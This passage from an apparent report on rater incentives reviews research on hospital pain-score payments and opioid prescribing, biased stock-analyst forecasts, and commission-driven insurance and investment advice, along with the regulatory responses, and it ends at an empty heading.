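Comparing prescriptions with scores does not show whether hospitals changed their behaviour because Medicare paid for scores. In *The Role of Patient Satisfaction in Hospitals' Medicare Reimbursements*, Liu, Gauri and Jindal (2020) studied the payments themselves using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group.

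Suppose pain scores rose by 4 points at hospitals in a payment scheme and by 2 points at similar hospitals outside it. The method attributes 2 of the 4 points to the scheme and assumes the other 2 would have happened anyway. This is correct only if both groups would have improved equally without the payments. To make that more likely, Liu and colleagues used propensity score matching, which uses recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each hospital was to be in the affected group and compares hospitals with similar estimates.

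Pain management was the only survey measure that improved significantly in response to the payments. Liu and colleagues concluded that dropping it from the formula might make the scheme less effective at improving patient satisfaction.

One significant result among several can be due to chance. If the payments had affected none of the survey's eight parts, and the results were independent, a standard 5 per cent test would still show a significant change, up or down, in at least one of them about 34 per cent of the time. But pain was the measure clinicians said they felt pressure to improve, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

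Higher pain scores alone do not show that hospitals prescribed more opioids. Staff could have raised the scores by asking about pain more often, explaining treatments better or using other drugs. To test whether opioid prescribing rose, researchers would have to make the same comparison with prescriptions as the outcome.

### Dropping the questions

In April 2016 an advocacy group, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, asked CMS to remove the pain questions from the survey. The group said the questions had encouraged "aggressive opioid use", as Gregory reports in *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*. The American Hospital Association wanted CMS to stop using the questions to set pay. A coalition of pain medicine societies disagreed and asked CMS to keep the questions until it had better ones, according to McKnight's.

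CMS (2016) announced in November that it would drop pain from the payment formula. It said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions influenced prescribing, but that it wanted to "eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications". Jena and colleagues had reported an association that year, but their study could not show what caused it, so CMS's claim about the evidence was defensible.

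The change took effect in the 2018 fiscal year, which began in October 2017. CMS also replaced the questions with new ones about how staff communicated with patients about pain. A doctor who refuses an opioid can still score well on such questions by explaining the decision carefully. But Awesome Capital's *CMS plans to cut pain management questions from patient experience survey* (2018) reports that CMS proposed removing the new questions too, only months after introducing them, on the advice of a White House commission on the opioid epidemic. Ashley Bateman writes in Heartland Daily News that CMS later announced their full removal.

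No study appears to have isolated the effect of these changes on prescribing. Comparing prescriptions before and after would be misleading, because many other things were also reducing them. In early 2016, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to prescribe opioids in smaller doses and only when patients needed them. States had also tightened their rules. *Assessment of Opioid Prescribing Practices* describes a health system that began a programme against overprescribing in October 2016, a month before CMS announced its decision. Prescribing already seemed to be falling nationally by then.

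A better study would compare hospitals in the payment scheme with hospitals outside it, such as critical access hospitals, which Medicare pays differently but which can choose to take part in the survey. If opioid prescribing fell faster at hospitals in the scheme after October 2017, that would suggest that the payments had encouraged prescribing. The comparison would be imperfect, because critical access hospitals are small and mostly rural.

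### What doctors believed the survey rewarded

Andrew Kolodny, who led Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, argued that studies of whether opioids raise scores missed the point. He told KFF Health News that many doctors thought opioids did raise scores, and that this belief was enough to put pressure on them. Lee and colleagues' result does not refute his argument, because a doctor who wrongly believes that patients reward opioids has the same reason to prescribe them as one who is right.

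Doctors could easily get this impression from individual patients. Suppose a hospital's doctors refuse opioids to one patient in 20, and a refusal lowers the chance that the patient will report "always" well-controlled pain from 70 to 50 per cent. The hospital's score falls only from 70 to 69 per cent. A doctor will remember the angry patients, but such a small fall would be hard to see in the hospital's results.

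If doctors are mistaken about what patients reward, telling them so may reduce overprescribing. Michigan OPEN, a group that works on opioid prescribing, used Lee and colleagues' findings to assure clinicians that they could cut initial prescriptions without harming patient satisfaction or their hospital's pay. If overprescribing does raise ratings, telling doctors the truth would only confirm the incentive, and the hospital or insurer would have to change what it pays for.

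Changing the payment formula does not necessarily change what doctors believe. Clinicians were still blaming the payment policy when Mazurenko and colleagues interviewed them between September 2017 and August 2019, almost entirely after the pain questions had stopped counting towards pay. A 2026 paper on spine surgery, *Novel objective-subjective pain assessment score results in decreased opioid prescription*, still describes hospital payments as having been "heavily influenced" by pain control and patient satisfaction.

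## Stock analysts judged by employers, clients and company managers

A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage, a firm that trades shares for investors, and typically follows about nine companies. For each one, the analyst forecasts earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) and recommends that investors buy, hold or sell. Investors can check an earnings forecast within about a year, when the company reports its results, whereas a patient may never learn that an antibiotic was useless. Despite this check, earnings forecasts have long been too high on average, apart from those made just before the results, as Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar (2019) note in *Broker Trading Volume*.

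An analyst has three kinds of rater. The employer decides pay and promotion. It earns commissions when clients trade through it and, if it is also an investment bank, underwriting fees when companies hire it to sell their new shares. The clients are professional investors, such as mutual fund managers, who vote on which brokers deserve their business and rank analysts in an annual poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. The managers of the companies an analyst covers can share information with friendly analysts and shut out critical ones.

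### Who moved up

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tested what employers reward. They had no data on pay, so they followed job moves among about 12,000 analysts at roughly 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Each year they classified the ten or so brokerages with the most poll winners as high-status and the rest as low-status. Analysts at high-status firms usually earn much more, so they counted a move into that group as a success and a move out as a setback.

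To measure accuracy, they ranked everyone who covered the same company by the size of their forecasting error and converted the rank to a score:

Score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

The best of eight analysts scores 100, the fifth about 43 and the worst 0. Ranking analysts separately for each company matters because some companies are harder to forecast than others. Hong and Kubik averaged each analyst's scores over three years. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast exceeded the average of the other analysts' forecasts.

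In a typical year 7.8 per cent of experienced analysts at high-status brokerages moved down, and 2.7 per cent of those at low-status ones moved up. The table shows how those chances differed for analysts with extreme records.

| Analyst's record | Chance of moving down | Chance of moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | 62% higher | 52% lower |
| Most accurate tenth | 32% lower* | 41% higher |
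| Most optimistic tenth, at equal accuracy | 38% lower | 90% higher |
| Least optimistic tenth, at equal accuracy | 10% higher* | 6% lower* |

*Not statistically significant.

Employers therefore rewarded both accuracy and optimism. The 90 per cent increase for optimism means the yearly chance of moving up nearly doubled, to about 5 per cent. This looks much larger than the reward for accuracy, but both estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the difference. Because the average forecast was already too high, analysts who went above it tended to be less accurate, which reduced their reward for accuracy.

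Low-status brokerages did little underwriting, so the optimistic analysts who moved up from them probably did not do so by winning underwriting business. Hong and Kubik suggest that employers valued analysts who could promote shares in general. They also point out that writing a convincing optimistic report takes skill, so some of these analysts may have moved up because their reports were persuasive rather than because their forecasts were high.

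Underwriting seems to have shifted the rewards further from accuracy towards optimism. Among analysts who covered no company their employer had recently taken public, being in the least accurate tenth raised the chance of moving down by about six percentage points. When such companies made up 5 per cent of those an analyst covered, that penalty was about two points smaller, and the protection from being in the most optimistic tenth rose from about two points to nearly five. Both changes were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than the usual 5 per cent.

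The penalty for inaccuracy also fell during the stock market boom, from 8.1 points in 1986–1995 to 4.6 points in 1996–2000. The protection optimism gave analysts rose from about two points to four, but that change could easily be due to chance. Employers may have cared less about accuracy then. A strong job market could also have protected inaccurate analysts, whatever their employers thought of them.

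### How optimism brings in trades

Brokerages earn commissions on trades, so they have a reason to like optimism from their analysts even when they have no underwriting business to protect. When an analyst raises a forecast, the brokerage's salespeople can call clients and suggest buying the shares, which any client can do. Bad news brings in fewer trades, because clients who don't own the shares would have to pay to borrow them before selling.

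Lehmer and colleagues measured 18 large brokerages' shares of the trading in a company's stock around the day the brokerage's analyst issued a forecast, using data from 2011 to 2015. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of forecast optimism raised a brokerage's share by 1.1 per cent of its average. The same move in forecast accuracy raised it by 1.3 per cent, and in the analyst's accuracy the year before by 2.2 per cent. A brokerage that normally handled 5 per cent of the trading would rise to 5.06, 5.07 and 5.11 per cent respectively.

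Analysts who attracted more trading at one brokerage also did so at the next, so the trading seems to have depended partly on the analyst. Those who attracted little were more likely to move to a smaller or lower-status firm. In a survey cited in an earlier draft of *Broker Trading Volume*, 44 per cent of analysts said that success at generating underwriting business or commissions was "very important" to their pay.

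Accuracy brought in at least as much trading as optimism. Even so, analysts whose optimistic forecasts had attracted more trading one year were more optimistic the next, while those rewarded in the same way for accuracy did not become more accurate. Lehmer and colleagues suggest that improving accuracy takes too much extra work to do within a year, whereas an analyst can raise a forecast with little effort. Rewarding both accuracy and optimism can therefore still make advice more optimistic.

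The study covers only trading in the days around a forecast. Professional investors also reward good research months later, when they vote on how to divide their trading among brokers, so the full reward for accuracy may be larger.

### Forecasts that a company can beat

Company managers benefit from high forecasts just after an earnings announcement and low ones just before the next. They can usually sell their own shares only after an announcement, and a high forecast for the coming year, issued at that point, helps to raise the share price. A low forecast just before the next announcement helps because share prices tend to do better when a company meets or beats the latest forecasts.

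An analyst trying to please a company that will earn $2.00 a share might forecast $2.20 early in the year and $1.98 shortly before the results. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, looked for this pattern in forecasts by 7,871 analysts from 1983 to 2000. Analysts who started too high and finished at or below actual earnings made more accurate final forecasts than other analysts and were less likely to lose their jobs. The researchers counted analysts as fired if they moved from a large brokerage to a small one or disappeared from the data, although some of them may have left for better jobs.

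Ke and Yu attribute the pattern to managers giving obliging analysts private information that improved their final forecasts. The pattern was stronger where managers were selling a lot of their own shares and where earnings were hard to predict, as one would expect if favours were involved. It also appeared at brokerages with no investment banking business. Ke and Yu counted final forecasts that were exactly right as "pessimistic", which could have made these analysts look accurate by definition, but the results were similar without those forecasts.

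In October 2000 an American regulation banned companies from privately disclosing important information to selected people. Ke and Yu cite a study by Chen and Matsumoto that supports this explanation. It found that analysts who upgraded a company's shares became more accurate than those who downgraded them, but only before the ban.

In this case, pleasing managers went together with accurate forecasting, at least as employers measured it. The analyst in the example gets a good score because the final forecast misses by only two cents. An investor who bought shares because of the early $2.20 forecast is still misled. Detecting this would require scoring the early forecasts too.

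Analysts who cover banks may have a further reason to please managers, because those banks could one day employ them. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2015), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied 283 analysts who covered both banks that employed analysts and companies that did not. For the possible employers, the analysts' forecasts were relatively high early in the year and relatively low at the end. They did not show this pattern for the other companies, so a cheerful temperament is an unlikely explanation. Horton and colleagues also cite similar evidence about credit rating analysts who later joined companies they had rated.

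### Telling two audiences different things

The best-known evidence that an analyst privately doubted his own public forecast comes from Merrill Lynch. In December 1999 its internet analyst, Henry Blodget, predicted that shares in the investment company CMGI, then trading between $120 and $160, would reach $300. In an internal email, he wrote that the shares were "going all the way to 5", according to IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002). By June 2002 they were worth less than a dollar. If Blodget held both views at the same time, he was misleading the public, but he could have changed his mind between the two statements.

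Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared what analysts told different investors, using data from 1993 to 2002. Small investors tended to follow recommendations and ignore changes in earnings forecasts. Large investors, mostly institutions such as mutual funds, followed the forecasts and discounted the recommendations, often selling when an analyst said "hold". An analyst who wanted to mislead only the small, less expert investors could therefore exaggerate the recommendation but not the forecast.

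The researchers compared analysts whose employer had underwritten a company's shares with other analysts who covered the same kind of company. The table shows how often each group was more positive than the average analyst.

| | Employer was an underwriter | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation above average | 69% | 54% |
| Earnings forecast above average | 39% | 35% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant. When Malmendier and Shanthikumar measured how far forecasts were from the average, the underwriters' analysts were more pessimistic than the others. The underwriters' analysts with the most positive recommendations also tended to have the lowest forecasts, whereas other analysts' positive recommendations went with higher forecasts, as one would expect from people who said what they believed.

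Sincere optimism can explain part of the bias. Analysts have some choice over which companies they cover and may choose the ones they like. Suppose ten analysts assess a company honestly, some guessing too high and some too low, and only the three most impressed cover it. Investors will then see three opinions that are too favourable on average, even though nobody has lied. Banks may also prefer to underwrite companies that their analysts already admire. Malmendier and Shanthikumar accept that such selection happens, but selection should raise an analyst's forecasts as well as the recommendations.

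A company can also be a good investment despite a weak year ahead, so a "buy" recommendation does not contradict a low forecast. The underwriters' analysts may sincerely have had more faith in the companies' distant future. If so, they would probably have forecast faster long-term growth, but their growth forecasts did not differ significantly from other analysts'. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because growth forecasts are often vague.

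The analysts' low earnings forecasts may not have been honest either, since they helped managers beat expectations. The comparison shows that sincere optimism cannot explain the whole pattern, but it does not show what any analyst believed. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) conclude that strategic distortion was common. In an earlier draft (2009), they report that it varied greatly between analysts and that the same analysts tended to repeat it.

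Giving relatively high recommendations and low forecasts for the same company seems to have helped analysts keep their jobs. Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who did this made less accurate forecasts for that company but were more likely to stay at their firm or avoid demotion the following year.

### Clients who can check

Institutional investors employ their own analysts and can recognize a distorted forecast. They also vote on analysts in the *Institutional Investor* poll, where skill at forecasting earnings is one of the main criteria. Analysts therefore have a reason to be careful with forecasts that institutions read, although they also lobby heavily for votes.

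But their approval is an imperfect safeguard. Ke and Yu found that analysts whose forecasts started high and later fell low enough for the company to beat were more likely to be poll winners. Winning also seems to have protected analysts from the consequences of mistakes. In Hong and Kubik's data, being among the least accurate raised a winner's chance of moving down by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for other analysts.

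Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that conflicts of interest made recommendations more optimistic, but that share prices and trading reacted as if investors allowed for this, even during the boom. Shares that conflicted analysts recommended did no worse over the following year. By contrast, Michaely and Womack, in earlier research cited by Malmendier and Shanthikumar, found that underwriters' "buy" recommendations on newly listed companies performed worse.

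Small investors could follow bad advice even if the market as a whole did not, because large investors account for much of the trading. If prices already allowed for the bias, small investors would have paid a fair price, but they might have traded too often or put too much money into a few shares.

### The 2003 settlement

After investigators published emails like Blodget's, American regulators reached the Global Research Analyst Settlement with ten large banks in 2003, and two more joined in 2004. The first ten paid nearly $1.4 billion. The settlement separated research from investment banking and stopped banks from using underwriting income to pay for research. New industry rules for almost all investment banks with analysts also limited contact between the two departments and banned linking analysts' pay to particular deals.

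Only 12 banks were in the settlement, so researchers could compare them with banks bound only by the industry rules. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) did this for 1998 to 2009 in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*. They measured how much more favourable an analyst's recommendation was than the median for the same company. They compared analysts whose employers did business with the company, including arranging its debt or advising on mergers, with analysts whose employers did not.

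According to the summary by Larocque (2017), the extra optimism towards clients fell by as much as 81 per cent at the 12 banks and had disappeared by the end of the period, but it remained strong at the other banks. Just after the settlement, the remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts hired before it, while newly hired analysts showed none. At the other banks, both old and new analysts were biased.

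Larocque concludes that the industry rules were largely ineffective and that the settlement worked by making biased advice more costly. The comparison makes a general market change an unlikely cause. However, it cannot show whether fines, bad publicity or stricter separation mattered most, because the 12 banks faced all three at once.

Other research also found improvements. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) reports that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the reforms. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the studies and concluded that they generally linked the settlement and industry rules with better recommendations. Small investors may have gained less. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*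 describes a later study of analysts' top picks, which found that recommendations improved for institutions but not for retail investors.

The settlement removed one reason for analysts to please a rater, but it also made their jobs scarcer, which may have given them more reason to please possible employers. Investment banks cut research spending by more than 40 per cent from its level in 2000, and Horton and colleagues found that analysts then favoured possible employers more strongly in their forecasts.

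The settlement's restrictions are no longer in force at Morgan Stanley, and probably not at the other banks. The banks asked the courts to end the remaining terms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, agreed in December 2025 (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). According to court records collected by NYU (2025), a federal court granted Morgan Stanley's request on 16 December and issued an order on UBS's request the same day.

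Analysts still come under Rule 2241, an industry-wide rule from 2015. The settlement often required a lawyer or compliance officer to be present when analysts and investment bankers spoke, whereas Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025) explains that Rule 2241 lets firms set their own policies for managing conflicts. Corwin and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because the banks that had only industry rules stayed biased. But those were older rules, and the 12 banks may keep the habits they developed under the settlement.

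### Paying for research separately

European regulators addressed trading commissions instead. From 2018, EU rules known as MiFID II required fund managers to pay for research separately from trades. Clients had previously paid for research by trading through the analyst's employer, which gave the analyst a reason to encourage trading. A separate fee weakens that reason. Lehmer and colleagues report that some institutional investors objected, saying fixed fees would make it harder to reward good research.

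Critics blamed the rule for a decline in research, especially on smaller companies, and the EU has since relaxed it. In 2021 the EU let firms combine payments for trading and research when the research covered companies worth less than €1 billion, but most firms did not want to run two billing systems, according to McCann FitzGerald's *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026). A 2024 law removed the size limit. Since 6 June 2026 EU rules have let firms pay for trading and research either together or separately, whatever the size of the company covered, although Ireland, for one, had not yet put the change into national law a few days before that date.

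Britain has allowed combined payments since August 2024, according to JD Supra's *UK allows bundled payments for third-party research and trading commissions*. McCann FitzGerald cites a Deloitte survey in which 87 per cent of British fund managers expected clients to fund at least half of their research budgets indirectly within two years, up from 7 per cent before the change.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../... amending Delegated Directive (EU) 2017/593* (2026) cites the shortage of research and the burden of separate payments as reasons for the reversal. Neither reason concerns whether separate payment had made analysts less biased. The investors' group Better Finance (2025) objected that combined payments could bring back hidden fees and influence where fund managers send their trades.

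In place of compulsory separation, firms must now assess each year the quality of the research they use, and act if it is poor. They do not have to compare providers, because the EU's markets regulator thought that would be too burdensome. Hong and Kubik's results suggest that comparison is useful, because an analyst's error relative to others covering the same company predicted career moves, while the average size of the error did not. A firm that looks only at error size may mistake an analyst whose companies are easy to forecast for a good one.

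## Insurance and investment sellers who agree with the customer

Unlike stock analysts, who rarely meet the small investors who follow their advice, people who sell insurance and investment funds usually meet their customers and can find out what they believe before recommending anything. Researchers can test how those beliefs affect the advice with an audit study, in which trained people pose as customers, follow a script about their needs and opinions, and record what real advisers recommend. The scripts are assigned to advisers at random, so any large difference in advice should come from the script. Researchers test chatbots in a similar way, by hinting at different opinions and comparing the answers.

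### Two kinds of life insurance

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, audited life insurance agents in two Indian cities. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance, which here includes similar "endowment" policies, costs far more but is also a savings plan that pays customers who survive.

A 35-year-old man who wanted 500,000 rupees (about $10,000) of life cover could buy an endowment policy from the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation of India for 25,186 rupees a year. He would pay for 16 years and receive about 878,000 rupees at 60. He could instead buy 25 years of term cover for 2,767 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates, which guaranteed 8 per cent interest. He would then have about 1,322,000 rupees at 60, roughly 50 per cent more than the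 endowment policy would pay, and his family would also receive more if he died at any point before then.

The agent earned much more from the worse product. One bank allowed agents a first-year commission of up to 35 per cent of the premium on whole life policies and 25 per cent on term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees from the whole life policy above and 700 rupees from the term policy.

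In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent proposed a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the customers add that they wanted risk cover and preferred to save in a bank. In 60 more pilot visits, only 9 per cent of agents recommended term insurance alone.

### What the customer had heard

The main experiment consisted of 557 visits to 304 agents. About half of the customers said they wanted to protect their families "at an affordable cost", which made term insurance suitable. The others said they wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it alone. That gave agents a plausible but weak reason to recommend whole life insurance. Customers who stop paying lose money, which could help them keep saving, but other Indian savings products also penalized early withdrawal and paid better returns.

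Each customer also said they had heard that one of the two products might be good for them. The researchers assigned this belief at random, independently of the customer's need, so some customers believed the wrong product might be good for them. The table shows how often the agent's recommendation included term insurance.

| What the customer needed | Had heard whole life was good | Had heard term was good |
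|---|---|---|
| Affordable cover | 13% | 25% |
| Help with saving | 2% | 12% |

Among customers who needed affordable cover, agents suggested term insurance about half as often to those with the mistaken belief. Overall, a favourable opinion of term insurance raised the share of agents who suggested it by about 10 percentage points, and a need for it raised the share by about 12. Agents therefore gave hearsay about as much weight as the customer's stated needs.

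However, agents did not always agree with the customer. They did not recommend term insurance to three quarters of the customers who needed it and had heard good things about it. Agents who did recommend it mostly added it to a whole life policy. Of all the customers who needed affordable cover, agents recommended whole life alone to 74 per cent and term insurance alone to 5 per cent.

An agent might reasonably treat the customer's opinion as a clue to his needs. Someone who has heard good things about whole life insurance may want help with saving without saying so. Anagol and colleagues reply that agents would then have given the opinion less weight when it contradicted the stated need, and they found no sign of this. But it is hard to tell how much weight agents gave to a contradictory opinion, because every customer expressed one opinion or the other. A stronger reason to doubt that agents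 were trying to infer needs is that an explicit statement of need had hardly more influence than a remark about what a friend had said.

Some of the bad advice was probably sincere. The official study guide for Indian agents described whole life insurance as a unique product that customers could not replicate. A follow-up survey in the published version (Anagol and colleagues, 2017) examined agents' limited product knowledge as well as their commissions. Agents also made absurd claims, such as that term insurance was "not for women" or only for government employees, and one offered a whole life policy but called it term insurance. But ignorance cannot explain why recommendations followed the customer's opinion, because customers were randomly assigned to agents, so those with different opinions met equally ignorant agents on average.

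An audit's results also depend on what the researchers consider good advice. Anagol and colleagues describe a study for the European Commission in which mystery shoppers made 1,200 visits to advisers in 27 countries. The researchers judged almost 60 per cent of the advice unsuitable. But they counted recommendations of shares or mutual funds as too risky, even though standard financial theory favours diversified portfolios that include shares. The Indian study's standard is firmer because it compares what the customer pays with what they receive.

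### Pleasing the customer or earning the commission

In India, agreeing with the customer could also help close the sale, so the audit cannot fully separate a wish to please from a wish to earn. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) reports an audit in which American advisers faced a clearer choice between the two. The auditors presented advisers with different investment portfolios.

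Some portfolios reflected return-chasing, the habit of buying investments that have recently done well. This tends to hurt investors but gives advisers trades to earn money on, and the advisers encouraged it. Other clients already held well-diversified portfolios of low-fee index funds, which copy a whole market. These portfolios were good for the clients, but an adviser could earn more by selling expensive funds. The advisers urged these clients to buy actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge higher fees.

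An adviser who wanted only to please would have praised both portfolios. But advisers contradicted clients whose portfolios were already sound, which suggests that they tended to put fees ahead of approval when the two conflicted. A third type of client held a portfolio that was risky because it relied heavily on one company's stock. Advice to sell that stock would have served both the client and an adviser hoping to sell something else, so it would have been weak evidence of the adviser's motives.

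The Indian agents' habit of adding term insurance to whole life also makes sense as a way to earn money. An agent's expected commission is the chance of a sale multiplied by the commission on it. With the illustrative commissions of 8,800 and 700 rupees, an agent who was certain to sell the term policy would still earn more on average by recommending whole life, provided that the customer had at least an 8 per cent chance of buying it:

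700 / 8,800 ≈ 8%

Adding a cheap term policy lets the agent acknowledge the customer's opinion without giving up the larger commission. In the experiment, the customer's opinion had no detectable effect on the total premium agents recommended. According to the published abstract, agents focused on the size of the premium rather than how much cover the customer needed.

The Indian design is therefore good for showing that a customer's opinion changes the advice, and the American design is good for showing that fees can outweigh that opinion. Neither included advisers who earned the same whatever the customer chose, a group researchers would need to measure how far advisers agree with customers simply to be liked.

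### Advisers who follow their own advice

A seller who recommends an expensive fund may believe in it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) tested this by examining how advisers invested their own money. The study used records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who had personal portfolios there. The advisers earned commissions on the mutual funds they sold and had no legal duty to put clients' interests first.

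The advisers made the same mistakes as their clients. They traded often, chased returns and preferred actively managed funds. The funds in the advisers' portfolios charged an average of 2.43 per cent a year, slightly more than the 2.36 per cent in their clients' portfolios. After costs and an adjustment for risk, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they could have earned from passive investments.

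The evidence suggests that advisers did not buy expensive funds only to persuade clients to do the same. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser chose to show it, and advisers kept investing in much the same way after they left the industry. The average adviser would also have done better by copying his clients. By contrast, Levitt and Syverson, cited by Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that estate agents left their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more.

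Many of the Canadian advisers were therefore mistaken but honest. Clients' choosing advisers who already shared their views explains at most part of the similarity between them. When an adviser died or retired and clients had to move to a new one, the clients' investments changed in ways that showed the new adviser's influence.

However, an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), reports that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. Incentives can also favour advisers whose sincere beliefs cost clients money. For example, a firm that profits from expensive funds may prefer to hire people who believe in them. The two Canadian firms did little such selection because their advisers were franchisees who needed only to meet the licensing rules, but an adviser still had to attract enough clients to stay in business. In a statement to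 a committee of the US House of Representatives, Schoar said that if many consumers know little about finance, advisers who exaggerate may draw customers away from honest ones.

### Customers who shop around

Competition could improve advice if customers visited more than one seller. In the main Indian experiment, half of the customers said their opinion came from a friend, and half said it came from another agent they were thinking of buying from. The source made no difference overall. But among customers who needed term insurance and had heard that whole life was good, agents included term insurance in their recommendation 19 per cent of the time when the suggestion came from a rival agent and 9 per cent when it came from a friend.

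An agent can look more competent and win the sale by correcting a rival's mistake, but not by correcting the customer's friend. Even so, agents who faced a rival did not tell these customers to buy term insurance alone. The result also comes from only 132 visits, in one of four combinations of need and belief, so it needs to be replicated.

A separate experiment of 217 visits varied how much the customer seemed to know. Agents included term insurance in their recommendations to 27 per cent of customers who said they knew the types of policy and 18 per cent of customers who said they did not. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and customers who claimed this knowledge were no more likely to be recommended term insurance alone.

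### Telling customers about the commission

Regulators often require advisers to disclose conflicts of interest so that customers can allow for them. India introduced such a rule during the audits, requiring agents to reveal their commission on unit-linked policies from 1 July 2010. These policies combine life insurance with an investment in shares. Anagol and colleagues compared 149 visits before the change with 108 after it, all by customers who asked about unit-linked policies.

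| Recommendation included | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-linked policy | 83% | 56% |
| Whole life policy | 15% | 43% |
| Term policy | 1% | 1% |

Agents moved customers from the product with a visible commission to one with a hidden commission, not to term insurance. Part of the change occurred because more of the later visits were to agents for state-owned insurers, who recommended unit-linked policies less often. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced the estimated fall in unit-linked recommendations from about 28 percentage points to 19. Agents had already been required to disclose total charges since earlier that year, so the new rule mainly revealed how much of those charges went to them.

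Agents could not have avoided a rule that covered every policy, but customers would still have had to use the information well. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people use such information well. In the experiment, as *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes it, one participant advised another on the value of a jar of coins. The recipient earned more for an accurate guess, but an adviser with a conflict of interest earned more when the recipient guessed high.

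Disclosing the conflict led advisers to exaggerate more, and their listeners did not discount the advice enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning and also expected listeners to discount what they said. As an invented example, suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, an adviser might say $23 and the listener might guess $22. With disclosure, the adviser might say $28, and a listener who took off $4 would guess $24. The listener is more sceptical after the warning, but the error grows from $2 to $4.

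In later work, the evidence that disclosure fails to protect people is stronger than the evidence that it harms them. Sah (2019) directly replicated the experiment in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). As in the original experiment, she found little or no evidence that disclosure made people discount the advice more, guess higher or become less accurate. The advisers in these experiments have no reputation to protect, unlike an insurance agent who hopes for repeat business.

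A customer who sees the conflict of interest may still feel unable to refuse. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosure could reduce trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it. Once people know that the adviser gains if they accept, refusing can feel like denying the adviser a favour. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could change their minds later, which suggests that a regulator could do more good with an independent warning and a cooling-off period.

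Many customers already suspect a conflict of interest. Deccan Chronicle's *Majority of life insurance customers say agents prioritize commissions over their needs* reports a survey by the Indian broker Upstox in which 63 per cent of life insurance buyers believed that agents had put their commissions first. Telling these customers that agents earn commissions would add little, though the size of the commissions might surprise them.

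Public disclosure of drug companies' payments to doctors has had mixed effects. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, including generic versions. But after a federal disclosure law, the average payment changed little and companies paid larger amounts to fewer doctors.

### Banning commissions and imposing a duty

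A more direct remedy is to stop product providers from paying the adviser. Britain banned commissions on investment advice in 2013, and Australia passed a similar reform in 2012. In the United States, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement savings by about 1 percentage point a year. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), by ideas42, the behavioural research group that helped to set up the American audit, puts the total cost of the conflicts at $17 billion a year. Both figures estimate what conflicts cost, and the gain from a ban could be smaller.

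The Canadian study is a reason to expect a smaller gain. Advisers went on buying expensive funds for themselves after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to earn commissions from. Clients whose advisers held the most expensive tenth of personal portfolios paid only 0.26 percentage points a year more in fees than clients whose advisers held the cheapest tenth. On the average client account of 55,300 Canadian dollars, that is about $144 a year, compared with about $553 for the 1-point gain that the Council expected. Nearly all the advisers favoured active funds, so moving clients to advisers who prefer cheaper funds would save them little. An adviser who sincerely believes in active funds can go on recommending them when paid by fee instead of commission.

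A ban on commissions also leaves advisers with some incentive to agree with clients. An adviser paid by the hour or by an annual fee gains nothing from steering a client towards one fund over another, but still loses income if the client leaves. Clients who enjoy chasing returns may prefer an adviser who encourages them. Repeating the American audit with advisers who receive no commissions would help to show how much they still agree with clients.

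The other legal remedy is a fiduciary duty, which requires advisers to put the client's interests ahead of their own. American brokers long had only a looser duty to give "suitable" advice. In 2016 the US Department of Labor extended fiduciary duty to advice on retirement accounts, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018. Since 2020 a separate SEC rule has required brokers to act in the best interest of ordinary investors.

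Such a duty makes it easier to punish an adviser who knowingly recommends a worse product. It has less effect on one who also buys the product he recommends for himself, because he can truthfully say he thought it was best. To improve his advice, a regulator or employer would have to check what he recommends, for instance by asking him to justify recommending any fund that costs more than a comparable index fund.

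### Judging the product before learning the bonus

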